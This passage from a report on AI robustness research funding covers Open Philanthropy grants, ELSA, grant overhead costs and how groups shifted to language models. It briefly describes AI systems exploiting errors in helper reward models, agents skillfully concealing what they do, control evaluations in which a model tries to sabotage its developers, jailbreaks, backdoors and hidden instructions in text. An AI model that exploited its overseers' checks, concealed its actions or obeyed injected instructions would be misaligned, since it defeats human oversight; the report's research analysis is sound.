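| SaTC | Continuing | $78.2 million in new projects in 2018; $60 million now expected | Cybersecurity in general | Expert review of proposals | Depends on the project | Open |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | $20 million planned | Safety without an adversary | Proof or rigorous testing | Two of the first 11 projects on generative AI | Closed to proposals; at least one award listed to 2027 |
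| AI Forge | From 2026 | Reportedly $0.75–3 million per project | Interpretability, control and robustness | Not yet clear | Aimed at leading companies' systems | No active projects by August |

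## Philanthropic funders and governments outside the United States

While GARD was running, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) funded adversarial robustness research at nine universities. It investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures has supplied most of the money. It picked individual researchers and usually supported them for three years, without the phases and numerical targets of DARPA's program. It later moved most of its technical funding to questions about language models.

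### Fourteen grants

Of the grants with known dates, the earliest and latest both went to Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz, who received a first in January 2021 and a second in January 2023 (Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz*). Two others date from August 2021 (Good Ventures' *University of Southern California*) and August 2022 (Good Ventures' *Arizona State University*).

| Researcher | University | Amount | Stated subject | Listed by |
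|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Adversarial robustness, early career | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Robustness, early career | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Adversarial examples | Open Philanthropy |
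| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Adversarial robustness, early career | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Adversarial robustness and unfamiliar data, early career | Good Ventures |
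| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Adversarial robustness, early career | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie, second grant | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Adversarial robustness; two graduate students | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Adversarial robustness, postdoctoral | Open Philanthropy |

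The 14 grants total about $5.9 million, less than a tenth of even the low estimate for GARD. A typical grant was $330,000 over three years, or $110,000 a year, enough for about one doctoral student. Splitting Maryland's GARD award equally would have given each professor slightly more per year.

Open Philanthropy mostly funded people who had already shaped the field. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, with two others, wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training that DARPA used as its benchmark, and their grants make up 42% of the money. Wagner had helped break the ten detectors and the 2018 conference defenses. Hein was one of the two inventors of AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. The grants therefore supported people who were good at breaking defenses as well as people who built them. GARD also needed people who could break defenses, but its ban on developing new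 attacks left less room for that work.

For 11 of the 14 grants, Open Philanthropy gave the same reason, that robustness research was "a means to improve AI safety", but did not explain how. It gave a slightly fuller reason for a much smaller contract, which reimbursed four researchers $2,351 for technology costs while they studied attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen. It expected this work to speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness". The reasoning was probably that a powerful system could behave well on almost every input and still do great harm on one, and adversarial examples were the best-developed way of studying such failures.

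None of the published grant descriptions limits the work to images, so a recipient could have switched to language models after 2022 without abandoning the grant's stated subject. Most of the recipients were known for research on image classifiers. The clearest exception was Jia, who works on language.

The grants could also last well beyond their award dates. When Xiao moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the remaining $180,707 of the $200,000 grant moved too. Good Ventures noted the transfer in March 2024, 19 months after the award.

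The table leaves out some related funding. Open Philanthropy gave Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley $1,111,000 in December 2019 for students working on robustness and several other subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*. It also paid the consulting firm WestExec $540,000 for a report on how the Defense Department should test deep learning systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *WestExec*. Ten of the 14 university grants were each smaller than that payment.

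Tom Goldstein, who led Maryland's GARD team, received $350,000 over three years to study how neural networks generalize. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland*, the grant came from an emergency call for researchers who had lost support from the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Goldstein was presumably one of these researchers, who, unlike GARD's teams, had no warning that their funding would end.

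### From optional to compulsory language models

According to abergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), Open Philanthropy opened its first large call for proposals on AI alignment on October 28, 2021. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The call came about nine months after Xie's first grant and more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Later calls moved further from the subject of the 14 grants.

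| Call | Timing | Money | Place for adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of deep learning systems | Opened October 2021 | $14.5–15.7 million awarded | Not one of the four directions |
| Benchmarks for language-model agents | November 2023 to July 2024 | $25 million awarded | Excluded |
| Real-world effects of language models | Closed May 2024 | $2 million awarded | Not a stated topic |
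| Technical AI safety | Applications closed April 2025 | About $40 million planned | Language models, plus some theory |

Open Philanthropy's four research directions in 2021 were measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful. It offered up to $1 million over two years and asked for a three-page report every six months, far less paperwork than GARD required. Applicants did not have to use language models, but those who did could use public ones such as GPT-2 or ask Open Philanthropy to pay for access to OpenAI's.

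Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022 and has published two totals for them. One is $15,700,072, while *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives $14,459,002. The difference probably comes from grants added or revised later. Either figure is more than twice the total for the 14 robustness grants.

Open Philanthropy made language models a requirement in its November 2023 call for proposals. The call offered funding for benchmarks that measure how well agents built on these models carry out long, realistic tasks, such as reworking a large body of code. Awards would range from $300,000 to $3 million. Open Philanthropy excluded proposals on whether agents resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, "even if they were studying the robustness of LLM agents". It wanted to know how capable an agent is when it does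 not refuse.

Some researchers had objected that robustness is part of real-world capability, because companies will hesitate to deploy an agent that strangers can easily manipulate. The funder said this was plausible but kept the exclusion. It had discussed the call with Nicholas Carlini and received comments on a draft from Florian Tramèr, two of the best-known researchers on adversarial attacks.

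The companion call on the effects of language models was much smaller. Coefficient Giving lists $2 million in grants from it, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. By February 2025 it had also opened a successor to the benchmark call, *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are*, which again asked for tests of AI agents.

The change was gradual. Xiao's grant and Xie's second one came after the 2021 call, so the two kinds of funding overlapped. But no robustness grant with a known date came after January 2023, so Open Philanthropy had probably wound down these grants at least a year before GARD's money ended.

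### What "adversarial machine learning" meant in 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) used the phrase again to name the first group of topics in its technical safety call, where it meant exposing "the vulnerabilities of an LLM (or a system that incorporates LLMs)". The topics were jailbreaks, backdoors, alternatives to adversarial training, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and "control evaluations", in which one team plays a model trying to sabotage its developers and another tries to stop it. Open Philanthropy marked four of the five as favorites.

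The call does not mention image classifiers. The closest topic is in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, which invites work toward "theories about adversarial robustness" as part of a wider study of why neural networks generalize. Those theories still had to be capable of applying to systems such as language models. GARD's learning theorists might have been able to argue that their work qualified, but a better defense against adversarial patches would not have clearly fit.

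Some of the mathematics carried over almost unchanged. Adversarial training works awkwardly on text because an attacker cannot nudge a word by 0.007, as one can with a pixel. The guide also describes adversarial training of language models as generalizing poorly and damaging their general abilities. One alternative is latent adversarial training, which applies the change inside the network. Call the first layers of the model h and the remaining layers g, so that the output for a prompt x is g(h(x)). The objective can be written as

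$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with the attacker's change δ moved from the input to the hidden activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Here y is a safe response, and L is large when the model departs from it. Activations vary continuously, so the attacker can follow the gradient again. The trainer also doesn't have to find a prompt that jailbreaks the model, which helps because nobody can search all possible prompts.

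Choosing ε is difficult. If it is too small, the training misses activations that a real jailbreak would produce, and if it is too large, the model learns to resist internal states that no prompt could cause. The guide suggests replacing the ball of radius ε with an ellipsoid stretched in the directions in which real activations vary most. Researchers studying pixel attacks have long faced the same question of what belongs in the permitted set S.

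The funder gave Lin Li and Yarin Gal $371,000 for research on adversarial training in a language model's latent space, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*. The grant was slightly larger than most of the individual robustness grants and funded a closely related method applied to a different kind of model.

Other skills transferred less well. The guide called for alternatives to adversarial training that improved a single model, and it excluded filters placed before or after the model. A text version of SAC, GARD's patch remover, would therefore have been ineligible in that category, though it might have fitted under control evaluations. For backdoors, the guide favoured catching a trigger while the model is running. Distinguishing clean models from trojaned ones, removing backdoors and reconstructing triggers had been the main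 tasks in IARPA's TrojAI, but the guide gave them lower priority because they are so difficult.

### Reasons for the change, and reasons to doubt it

Open Philanthropy was worried about AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. The 2025 call describes a situation in which agents with roughly human abilities do much of the world's office work, so it matters that they follow rules reliably. It also describes one in which systems are so far beyond human ability that safety methods that depend on people noticing problems no longer work. Image classification errors, such as mistaking a panda for a gibbon, are only distantly related to either danger.

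The guide distinguishes competent failures, such as an agent skillfully concealing what it is doing, from incompetent ones, such as an agent misunderstanding a request. The funder wanted studies of competent failures because it expected incompetent ones to become rarer as models improve. It was also "more interested in safety", meaning misbehavior that arises when nobody is trying to cause it, than in security. Adversarial examples in the usual sense require someone who is trying to cause the misbehavior.

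The practical case for leaving image robustness was also fairly strong. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications have no immediate need for adversarially robust models. Defenses are expensive and reduce accuracy, and a company can often lower the risk by designing the rest of the system differently. For example, a bank that reads checks by machine can send large or unusual ones to a clerk. This argument is about present-day uses, though, and a military drone may not have a person available to check its decisions.

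Years of research had also produced disappointing defenses. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described one from a leading security conference. Following the gradient in the direction meant to increase the model's error made the model more accurate, and the paper presenting the defense offered an argument for why. Carlini reversed the sign by changing one character in the code. The model's accuracy was 5% under this attack, compared with 92% on clean images.

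Carlini's lesson from such cases was that claims about jailbreak defenses deserve even more suspicion. Researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about any other part of adversarial machine learning, and they still make mistakes like this with a fixed set of images and an exact limit on the attacker. A funder could reasonably draw a different lesson, that another defense paper would be worth little. Moving to language models made the subject more relevant to the funder's concerns but also harder to measure.

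The expectation that failures caused by incompetence will fade is doubtful for adversarial errors. Ordinary image classifiers became very accurate without becoming hard to fool, and the robustness gains on CIFAR-10 came from training specifically against attacks.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives safety funders a more direct reason to care about robustness. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system use other models as helpers, for example to score its answers during training. The main system is rewarded for any answer the helper scores highly, even if the high score is a mistake. Training therefore searches for the helper's errors much as an attacker would, even with no human adversary involved.

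Suppose a helper approves one in every thousand bad answers. A reviewer checking a few dozen answers would probably not notice. But if the system produces 100,000 bad answers during training, the helper will approve about 100 of them, and the system will learn to produce more like those.

FAR.AI's analysis rates alignment plans by how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helpers. It finds some risk in every plan and a high risk in many. The ratings are explicitly subjective, so they are better read as an argument than as a measurement. FAR.AI is less concerned about flaws in a main system that is already aligned, since that system might be able to repair itself, but acknowledges that even superintelligent systems may never become robust.

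This argument supports robustness research in general more than it supports work on images. The helpers are mostly language models, and a funder could accept every step of the argument and still prefer the 2025 list. That list includes systems that exploit errors in human feedback, but according to the guide, merely showing that a learned reward model can be exploited is not of interest. This excludes part of the problem that FAR.AI describes.

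The case for keeping some image research is that a doctoral student can train and attack a small classifier on inexpensive hardware, and everyone can agree on whether the attack succeeded. This makes it a good setting for finding out why networks are vulnerable at all. That would justify a modest continuing program on theory and evaluation, but not spending much on another few points of CIFAR-10 accuracy.

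Open Philanthropy's choice may also be weaker evidence about the merits of image robustness than it seems. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its topics were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A small staff has to specialize, and Open Philanthropy still allowed proposals on other topics, though at a lower priority.

### Funders that started with advanced AI

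Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organization founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, came to AI safety later, announcing $10 million for research in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's guide directs applicants to another Schmidt Sciences call, SAFE-AI, under the topic of estimating the probability of rare misbehavior. Like robustness research, this topic concerns worst-case behavior, but it focuses on failures that are too rare to find by ordinary sampling and don't require an attacker. Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have had an earlier program on image classifiers.

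The British government set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to study the most advanced AI models. In October 2024 the institute offered £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000, for research on protecting society from the effects of AI, such as deepfakes and failures in health care or finance. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, offered up to £1 million per project for research on keeping advanced systems under control and acting as intended.

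Canada's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, joined the Alignment Project as a partner, as did Schmidt Sciences. Funders that joined the project also shared its definition of the problem, so a group that wanted to work on adversarial patches could not treat the project and these two partners as three independent places to apply.

### ELSA, the European network

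The European Union is the clearest example of a government that kept robustness among its funding priorities. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network of universities, research institutes and companies, began in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The EU gave it about €7.4 million under a 2021 call for centers of excellence in AI, according to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. Britain and Switzerland added about €2.5 million for their own members, and the network started with 26 institutions, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022).

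ELLIS Freiburg lists "Technical Robustness and Safety" first among ELSA's research programs. The others cover privacy, human oversight, and moving research into industry. ELSA does not seem to have published how much each program received or how its money was split between image and language models.

The €10 million was spread thinly across 26 institutions, an average of about €385,000 each, or €96,000 a year over four years. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* lists shares of €415,000 for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, €209,500 for the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and €75,000 for the Polytechnic University of Turin. KTH's share is about €52,000 a year, which would probably not cover the full cost of one researcher. DARPA's request for GARD in fiscal 2020 was larger than ELSA's whole budget.

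ELSA was meant to connect groups that already had other funding. It runs shared benchmarks and pays for researchers, including doctoral students, to visit one another's laboratories. By June 2025 it had also given 12 small companies €60,000 each, according to the Computer Vision Center's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025). These awards total €720,000, nearly a tenth of the EU grant. Membership offered a robustness group contacts and a little money, but it could not replace a GARD award.

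The extension to August 2026 seems to have added no money, since the EU grant is still about the size announced at the start. The longer schedule meant that a European program with robustness in its title outlasted GARD by roughly two years.

Europe turned to newer models through later funding calls and kept ELSA's own programs in place. In slides from April 2026, ELSA (2026) lists a follow-on project called ELLIOT, funded under a 2024 call, on "Multimodal Generalist Foundation Models". Such models handle several kinds of data, typically including images and text, so researchers who know how to attack images can still contribute. Another proposal, under a 2025 call, was still awaiting a decision. ELSA was also working with SaferAI on how much AI increases cybersecurity risks.

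National programs in Europe still treat the security of AI systems as a separate subject. ELSA's members advise a Swedish center for research on the cyber-resilience of AI systems, supported by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, and SequoIA, a French research cluster on security and confidence in AI. Neither program's title mentions language models. German researchers also received money from foreign philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's three grants to Tübingen total $1,465,000, slightly more than MIT received and seven times KTH's share of ELSA funding in nominal terms.

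## How grants steer the topics of a university group

Research grants mostly pay people. In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) matched payment records from 72 American university campuses to biomedical publications and found that labs with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, spent 68% of their direct costs on employees. Most of the rest went to suppliers and partners at other institutions. The university usually pays a professor's salary, and grants cover summer pay, but students and postdocs get most of their pay from grants. A funder therefore influences a group's topics mainly by determining whom the professor can hire and for what work.

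### From an award to a thesis

Suppose a professor's GARD money arrived in early 2020. The professor offers a place to a doctoral student, who starts that autumn and spends much of the first year taking courses and learning the group's code. The student's first project comes from the award's task list, because the professor has promised DARPA results on those tasks. A machine learning thesis is typically a few related papers, so by the third year the student has a strong reason to stay with the subject.

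A doctorate commonly takes five or six years, so this student finishes in 2025 or 2026, a year or two after the GARD funding ends. Another funder pays for the last part of the thesis, but the topic is still the one DARPA chose. New grants pay for new students, who work on the topics those grants cover. A group can therefore appear committed to an old subject for years while every recent arrival works on something else.

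A professor has to look for the next award long before the current one ends. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) reports that winning or renewing an NIH grant takes between 8 and 20 months. If computer science is similar, a GARD team whose money ended in early 2024 would have needed to apply between mid-2022 and mid-2023, around the time ChatGPT came out.

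Reviewers like to see preliminary results, so the professor may ask a student to spend a few months on a small experiment that fits the new call. If the proposal is funded, the experiment grows into the project. Even without funding, the group has some code, a partly written paper and a student who knows the new subject, and it may continue the work anyway.

When no new award arrives in time, the professor can ask the funder for an extension, which helps only if there is money left. Otherwise the professor cuts travel and computing, lets the postdocs' contracts run out, and moves students to teaching jobs or another grant, so the people who ran the experiments may leave.

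### How many people $3.1 million supports

Maryland's GARD award was $3.1 million over four years, or $775,000 a year. Part of that was overhead, which a university charges as a percentage of direct costs. The University of Maryland's rate for on-campus research is 56%, according to *Implementation of New Indirect Cost and Fringe Benefit Rates* (O'Shea, 2025). The GARD award's rate may have been slightly different, because an award keeps its rate until it ends and this one began under an earlier agreement, announced in *New Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* (Locascio, 2018).

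Overhead does not apply to everything. The standard base includes pay, benefits, supplies, services and travel, but it leaves out tuition and equipment, as University of Maryland, Baltimore explains in its own rules. The yearly cost of one person is then

$$\text{cost} = (1+r)\,(\text{pay}+\text{benefits}) + \text{tuition}$$

where r is the overhead rate.

The calculation below sets a student's pay at the minimum 12-month doctoral stipend in the University of Maine's *Institutional Information*. Tuition is 18 credits a year at the $557 per credit that the University of Maine (2024) lists for state residents. The benefits and overhead rates are Maryland's, and the postdoc's salary is an assumed round figure.

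| Yearly cost | Doctoral student | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $31,333 | $65,000 |
| Benefits (22.7% and 30.7%) | $7,113 | $19,955 |
| Overhead (56%) | $21,530 | $47,575 |
| Tuition | $10,026 | None |
| Total | $70,002 | $132,530 |

The six professors could have supported 11 students if they had spent the whole award on them. A more realistic plan of two postdocs and four students would cost $545,000 a year, leaving about $230,000, or $147,000 after overhead, for the professors' summer pay, travel and computing. The university would collect about $264,000 a year in overhead, roughly a third of the award.

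So $3.1 million supports about six full-time researchers for four years, or one per professor. Six is probably an overestimate, because living near Washington costs more than living in Maine and Maryland's stipends are likely to be higher.

At Maryland's full overhead rate, Open Philanthropy's typical robustness grant of $110,000 a year would pay for one student and leave $40,000 for everything else. If the foundation allowed only 10% overhead, a student would cost $52,300, and the grant would cover either two students, with about $5,000 left over, or one postdoc.

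The university forgoes about $35,000 a year in overhead on those two students, but a philanthropic dollar pays for more of the professor's research than a federal one, because two students at the full overhead rate would cost $140,000.

Overhead rules also affect how a group buys computing. At an overhead rate of 56%, $50,000 of rented cloud computing costs the award $78,000 if the university treats it as an ordinary service. A $50,000 server counts as equipment, which carries no overhead, so it costs the award $50,000. This gives a machine learning group with a federal grant a reason to own its hardware, which it can keep using after the award ends.

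### The 15% limit on defense overhead

In 2025 the Defense Department tried to limit overhead on university research grants to 15%. The limit would have cut overhead for the same two postdocs, four students and other expenses from $264,000 to $71,000 a year, and the total cost from $775,000 to $582,000.

The effect on research would have depended on who kept the $193,000. If the award stayed the same size, the professors could have hired three more students. If the department reduced the award, they would have had the same staff, and the university would have lost money it uses for buildings, electricity and administration. The university might then have charged the group for space or power, or declined the award. Universities argued that the limit would halt research and force cutbacks across the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Research Universities Defeat DoD Cap on Research Cost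 Rates* (2025). That is probably an exaggeration for a group that mainly needs desks and graphics processors, although cooling the processors is also an overhead cost.

The limit might not have applied to every GARD team. Procurement rules forbid the Defense Department to limit a university's overhead under a contract unless it applies the same limit to all other organizations doing similar work. O'Shea cites this rule to explain Maryland's separate 58.5% rate for defense contracts. UMIACS called the Maryland award a grant, but it may have been a contract.

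The limit is not in force. Universities and their associations sued, and Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, temporarily blocked it on June 17, 2025 (ACE, *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates*, 2025). In July, Murphy noted that courts had already stopped three similar attempts by other agencies (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief*, 2025). In its final judgment on October 15, the court struck down the two memos behind the policy, calling the policy "invalid, arbitrary and capricious, and contrary to law" (AAU, *Federal Court Vacates DOD Indirect Cost Cap Policy and Grants Declaratory Judgment*, 2025). The government appealed, then moved to dismiss its own appeal on February 10, 2026 (AAU, 2026).

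The government also let the deadline pass for appealing a parallel NIH case to the Supreme Court, according to APLU (2026), an association of public universities. Congress included language against a 15% limit in its fiscal 2026 spending bills (NAICU, *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, 2026).

In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a rule for federal grants that would leave negotiated overhead rates alone but tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates when proposals are otherwise equal. APLU's *Key Issues within OMB Uniform Guidance Revision Proposal* (2026) also describes a requirement that an agency expressly approve conference costs in the terms of an award. This would cause more trouble in machine learning than in most fields, because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences.

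The same proposal would let an agency end a grant that no longer fits its priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination". A professor could no longer count on a four-year grant running its full term, and it would be unwise to base a thesis on a subject that the next officials might dislike. The budget office cannot finalize the rule before mid-December 2026, and opponents are likely to challenge it in court. However, NSF has already proposed matching rules, according to Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*.

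### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH's targeted calls, which set money aside for a subject that NIH has chosen, to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new subject. Scientists can also propose their own subjects in NIH's open competitions, so a targeted call has to attract them away from what they would otherwise do.

Myers paired scientists with calls, about 20.2 million pairs in all, and recorded whether each scientist applied. That happened in only about one pair in 1,800. A text-matching algorithm scored how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier papers. In simplified form, the model is

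$$\Pr(\text{apply}) = F(s) + G(p) + \delta \hat{n} + \gamma X$$

Here s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, p is the money offered, n̂ is the number of competitors the scientist expects, and X stands for other features of the call. F and G describe how similarity and money affect the chance of applying, and δ and γ are weights. Knowing these lets Myers calculate how much p must rise to offset a given fall in s.

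Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year and calls the change of direction "qualitatively small". Myers's appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Choosing to test a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus next, rather than a dengue vaccine in the same species, appears to be a move of roughly one standard deviation.

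NIH's targeted awards were only about 9% larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, far short of four times as large. This small premium is enough because the scientists who apply are mostly those already close to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the subject raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

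This makes it doubtful that a funder can get an established group to change direction much with a grant of ordinary size. But Myers's figure applies to scientists who could still apply for money to continue their old work. A robustness group whose program has ended, and whose other funders have moved to language models, has fewer such options and might change subject without being offered a larger grant. NSF's general cybersecurity program remained open to work on adversarial examples, so such a group could still apply there to continue its old work.

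A call for proposals can also influence researchers it doesn't fund. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared winners of targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. In a working-paper version (2023), they reported that applicants' research moved toward the subject of the call more than non-applicants' did, but winners moved no faster than rejected applicants.

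Preparing a proposal may have changed what unsuccessful applicants wanted to study, or they may have found funding elsewhere. Scientists may also apply when they are already moving toward a subject, and matching them with non-applicants can't entirely rule this out. In any of these cases, a list of grant recipients is a poor measure of how many groups a call for proposals affected.

Changing subject costs money, and it may also reduce the impact of a researcher's work. In a study of millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work, in nearly every field. Some of this decline may reflect who chooses to move, but a professor deciding whether to stop working on image classifiers would reasonably expect the first few papers on a new subject to do less well.

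The length of a grant also matters. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms to a representative sample of American academics. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. An assistant professor with four years of DARPA money still faces a tenure decision, and may stay with a subject that reliably produces papers. However, researchers may respond differently to real grants than to hypothetical ones.

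### What a funding gap does to staff

Tham and colleagues studied only renewed R01s, NIH's standard research grant, which lasts four or five years. In more than 20% of these renewals, the new money arrived over 30 days late, so the researchers could compare labs that had a funding gap with similar labs that did not. Because both kinds of lab won their renewals, the difference between them is unlikely to come from NIH rejecting weaker science. The researchers used tax and census records to track what happened to the staff.

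In labs with a single R01, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to have no job in the United States. For students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points (about 60%). About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of a gap seem to have left the country. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than peers in labs without a gap.

The gap had no measurable effect on professors' employment. It also didn't affect staff in labs with more than one R01, presumably because the professor could pay them from another grant. Gaps of over 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, perhaps because people start looking for work as soon as their pay becomes uncertain. One professor told Tham and colleagues about a technician who took another job before the money came through.

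Everyone knew GARD's planned end date from the start, so its end may not have done more damage than a late renewal, even though the funding stopped permanently. Maryland's award was also too small to support six professors' groups by itself, so most of the professors probably had other grants. Those who did could keep their students but move them to the subject of a grant that was still active.

Any effect on publications takes time to appear. Sattari and colleagues estimate that an extra $100,000 leads to about 0.8 more papers by a lab's staff over the next three years, more than half of them in the third. If that held for machine learning, papers from GARD's last full year of funding would still be coming out in 2026. Only about 0.12 of those 0.8 papers acknowledge the lab's grants, so a search for GARD in acknowledgments may miss much of the later work by its students and postdocs, on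 adversarial robustness or other topics.

### From biomedicine to computer science

Most of these numbers come from biomedicine, where changing subject can require new animals, new permits and equipment that, according to Myers, often costs more than $100,000 an item. A machine learning group can attack a small language model on the processors it already uses for images. It still has to learn a new literature, but some of the mathematics carries over, and experiments take weeks instead of years. Persuading a group to move from attacks on images to attacks on text therefore probably takes less than a fourfold increase in funding. There seems to be no comparable estimate for computer science.

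The results on funding gaps apply partly to machine learning. As in biomedicine, students and postdocs work on temporary contracts, while their professors have more secure jobs. But biomedical staff who lost funding also became less likely to work in American companies, whereas a machine learning postdoc can often double or triple a university salary by joining one. A gap in GARD money might well have led a postdoc to a better-paid job, but the university would still have lost someone who knew how to build and test a defense.

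Companies also support groups directly, through gifts, fellowships, internships and free computing time. Like a second R01, this money could keep a group together when a federal award ends. It does less to keep the group on its old subject, because the companies with the most to give were building language models. A student who spent the summer of 2023 at one of them would probably have come back with a language-model project, whatever grant paid for the rest of the year.

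That makes the effect of grants on topics harder to isolate in robustness research than at NIH. Myers could study how roughly 140,000 scientists responded to many funding calls that differed in subject and size. Robustness researchers had only a handful of funders, and most of these moved in the same direction within about two years, while employers and students did too.

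## What the robustness groups did after 2022

In January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, researchers at the University of Maryland posted *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Their method makes a language model slightly favor certain words, following a rule that changes as the text goes on. Anyone who knows the rule can test whether a text came from the model. The paper's acknowledgments list GARD, which continued for at least another year, so at least one GARD team was working on language models while DARPA was still funding it.

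### Groups with GARD money

Maryland credited GARD alongside six other funders: the research offices of the Navy and the Air Force, NSF, Open Philanthropy, Amazon and Capital One. The acknowledgment does not show what each one paid for, so GARD may have covered a few months of one student's salary or much more. DARPA had listed text as optional for GARD's defense teams, so work on language was allowed, although a watermark does not protect a model against deception.

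The group followed up in June 2023 with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, which credits the same funders. It tests whether the watermark survives when people or other models rewrite the text, which is a robustness question even though it involves no images or classifiers. That year, researchers were also still extending Deep Partition Aggregation, Maryland's earlier defense against poisoned data.

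Both papers list award number HR00112020007, which falls between the number on a theory paper that credits GARD and the number on RAILS, the classifier modeled on the immune system. This makes it more likely that GARD paid for RAILS too.

At Georgia Tech, by contrast, some of the people who wrote *Robust Principles*, a 2023 paper with Intel about image classifiers, were still working on images three years later. ShengYun Peng, who led that paper, and Duen Horng Chau of Georgia Tech co-wrote ARMOR, an August 2026 paper included in Waseda University's list of new papers on adversarial examples. ARMOR is about making object detectors for aerial images harder to attack when training data is scarce. The subject is close to GARD's tests on overhead images, though the paper came more than two years after the program's planned end. It is unclear who paid for the work, and one paper does not show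 what else the group was working on.

Two other people on the August 2026 list probably have links to GARD. Omar Montasser's proof about bagging continues theoretical work that GARD seems to have supported in 2020. Ren Wang, apparently the first author of RAILS, has a paper on defending a network against several types of bounded change at once.

These cases show that some people kept working on the subject after the funding ended, but a list of papers on adversarial examples is unlikely to include those who left. Johns Hopkins, which developed the patch remover SAC with Maryland and credited GARD for it, is harder to follow because there seems to be no published account of what its robustness researchers did after 2022.

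### Groups without it

Carnegie Mellon is the most useful comparison because Zico Kolter's group there has no known GARD award and changed subject within months of the Maryland group. Kolter had an Open Philanthropy grant for adversarial robustness, and his biography for a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning lists a DARPA Young Faculty Award. The comparison is therefore with a group whose leader had DARPA funding, though none known to be from GARD.

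In the summer of 2023, Kolter and colleagues published an attack on the safety training of chatbots. In his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that December, Kolter (2023) said he had thought he was finished with adversarial attacks, but "just when you think you're out, they pull you back in". He did not say why he had wanted to leave. Later in the talk, he said that computer vision researchers had worked on the same problem for ten years and made little progress. He added that defenses existed, but they made models so much worse at their ordinary tasks that nobody chose to use them.

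Kolter worried about language models inside larger systems, where they read text from strangers and may follow instructions hidden in it. This concerned him more than getting a 2023 chatbot to explain how to hotwire a car, which he did not think was very dangerous. The risk of hidden instructions is a better practical reason to study attacks than most image researchers had, and it had nothing to do with a particular funder.

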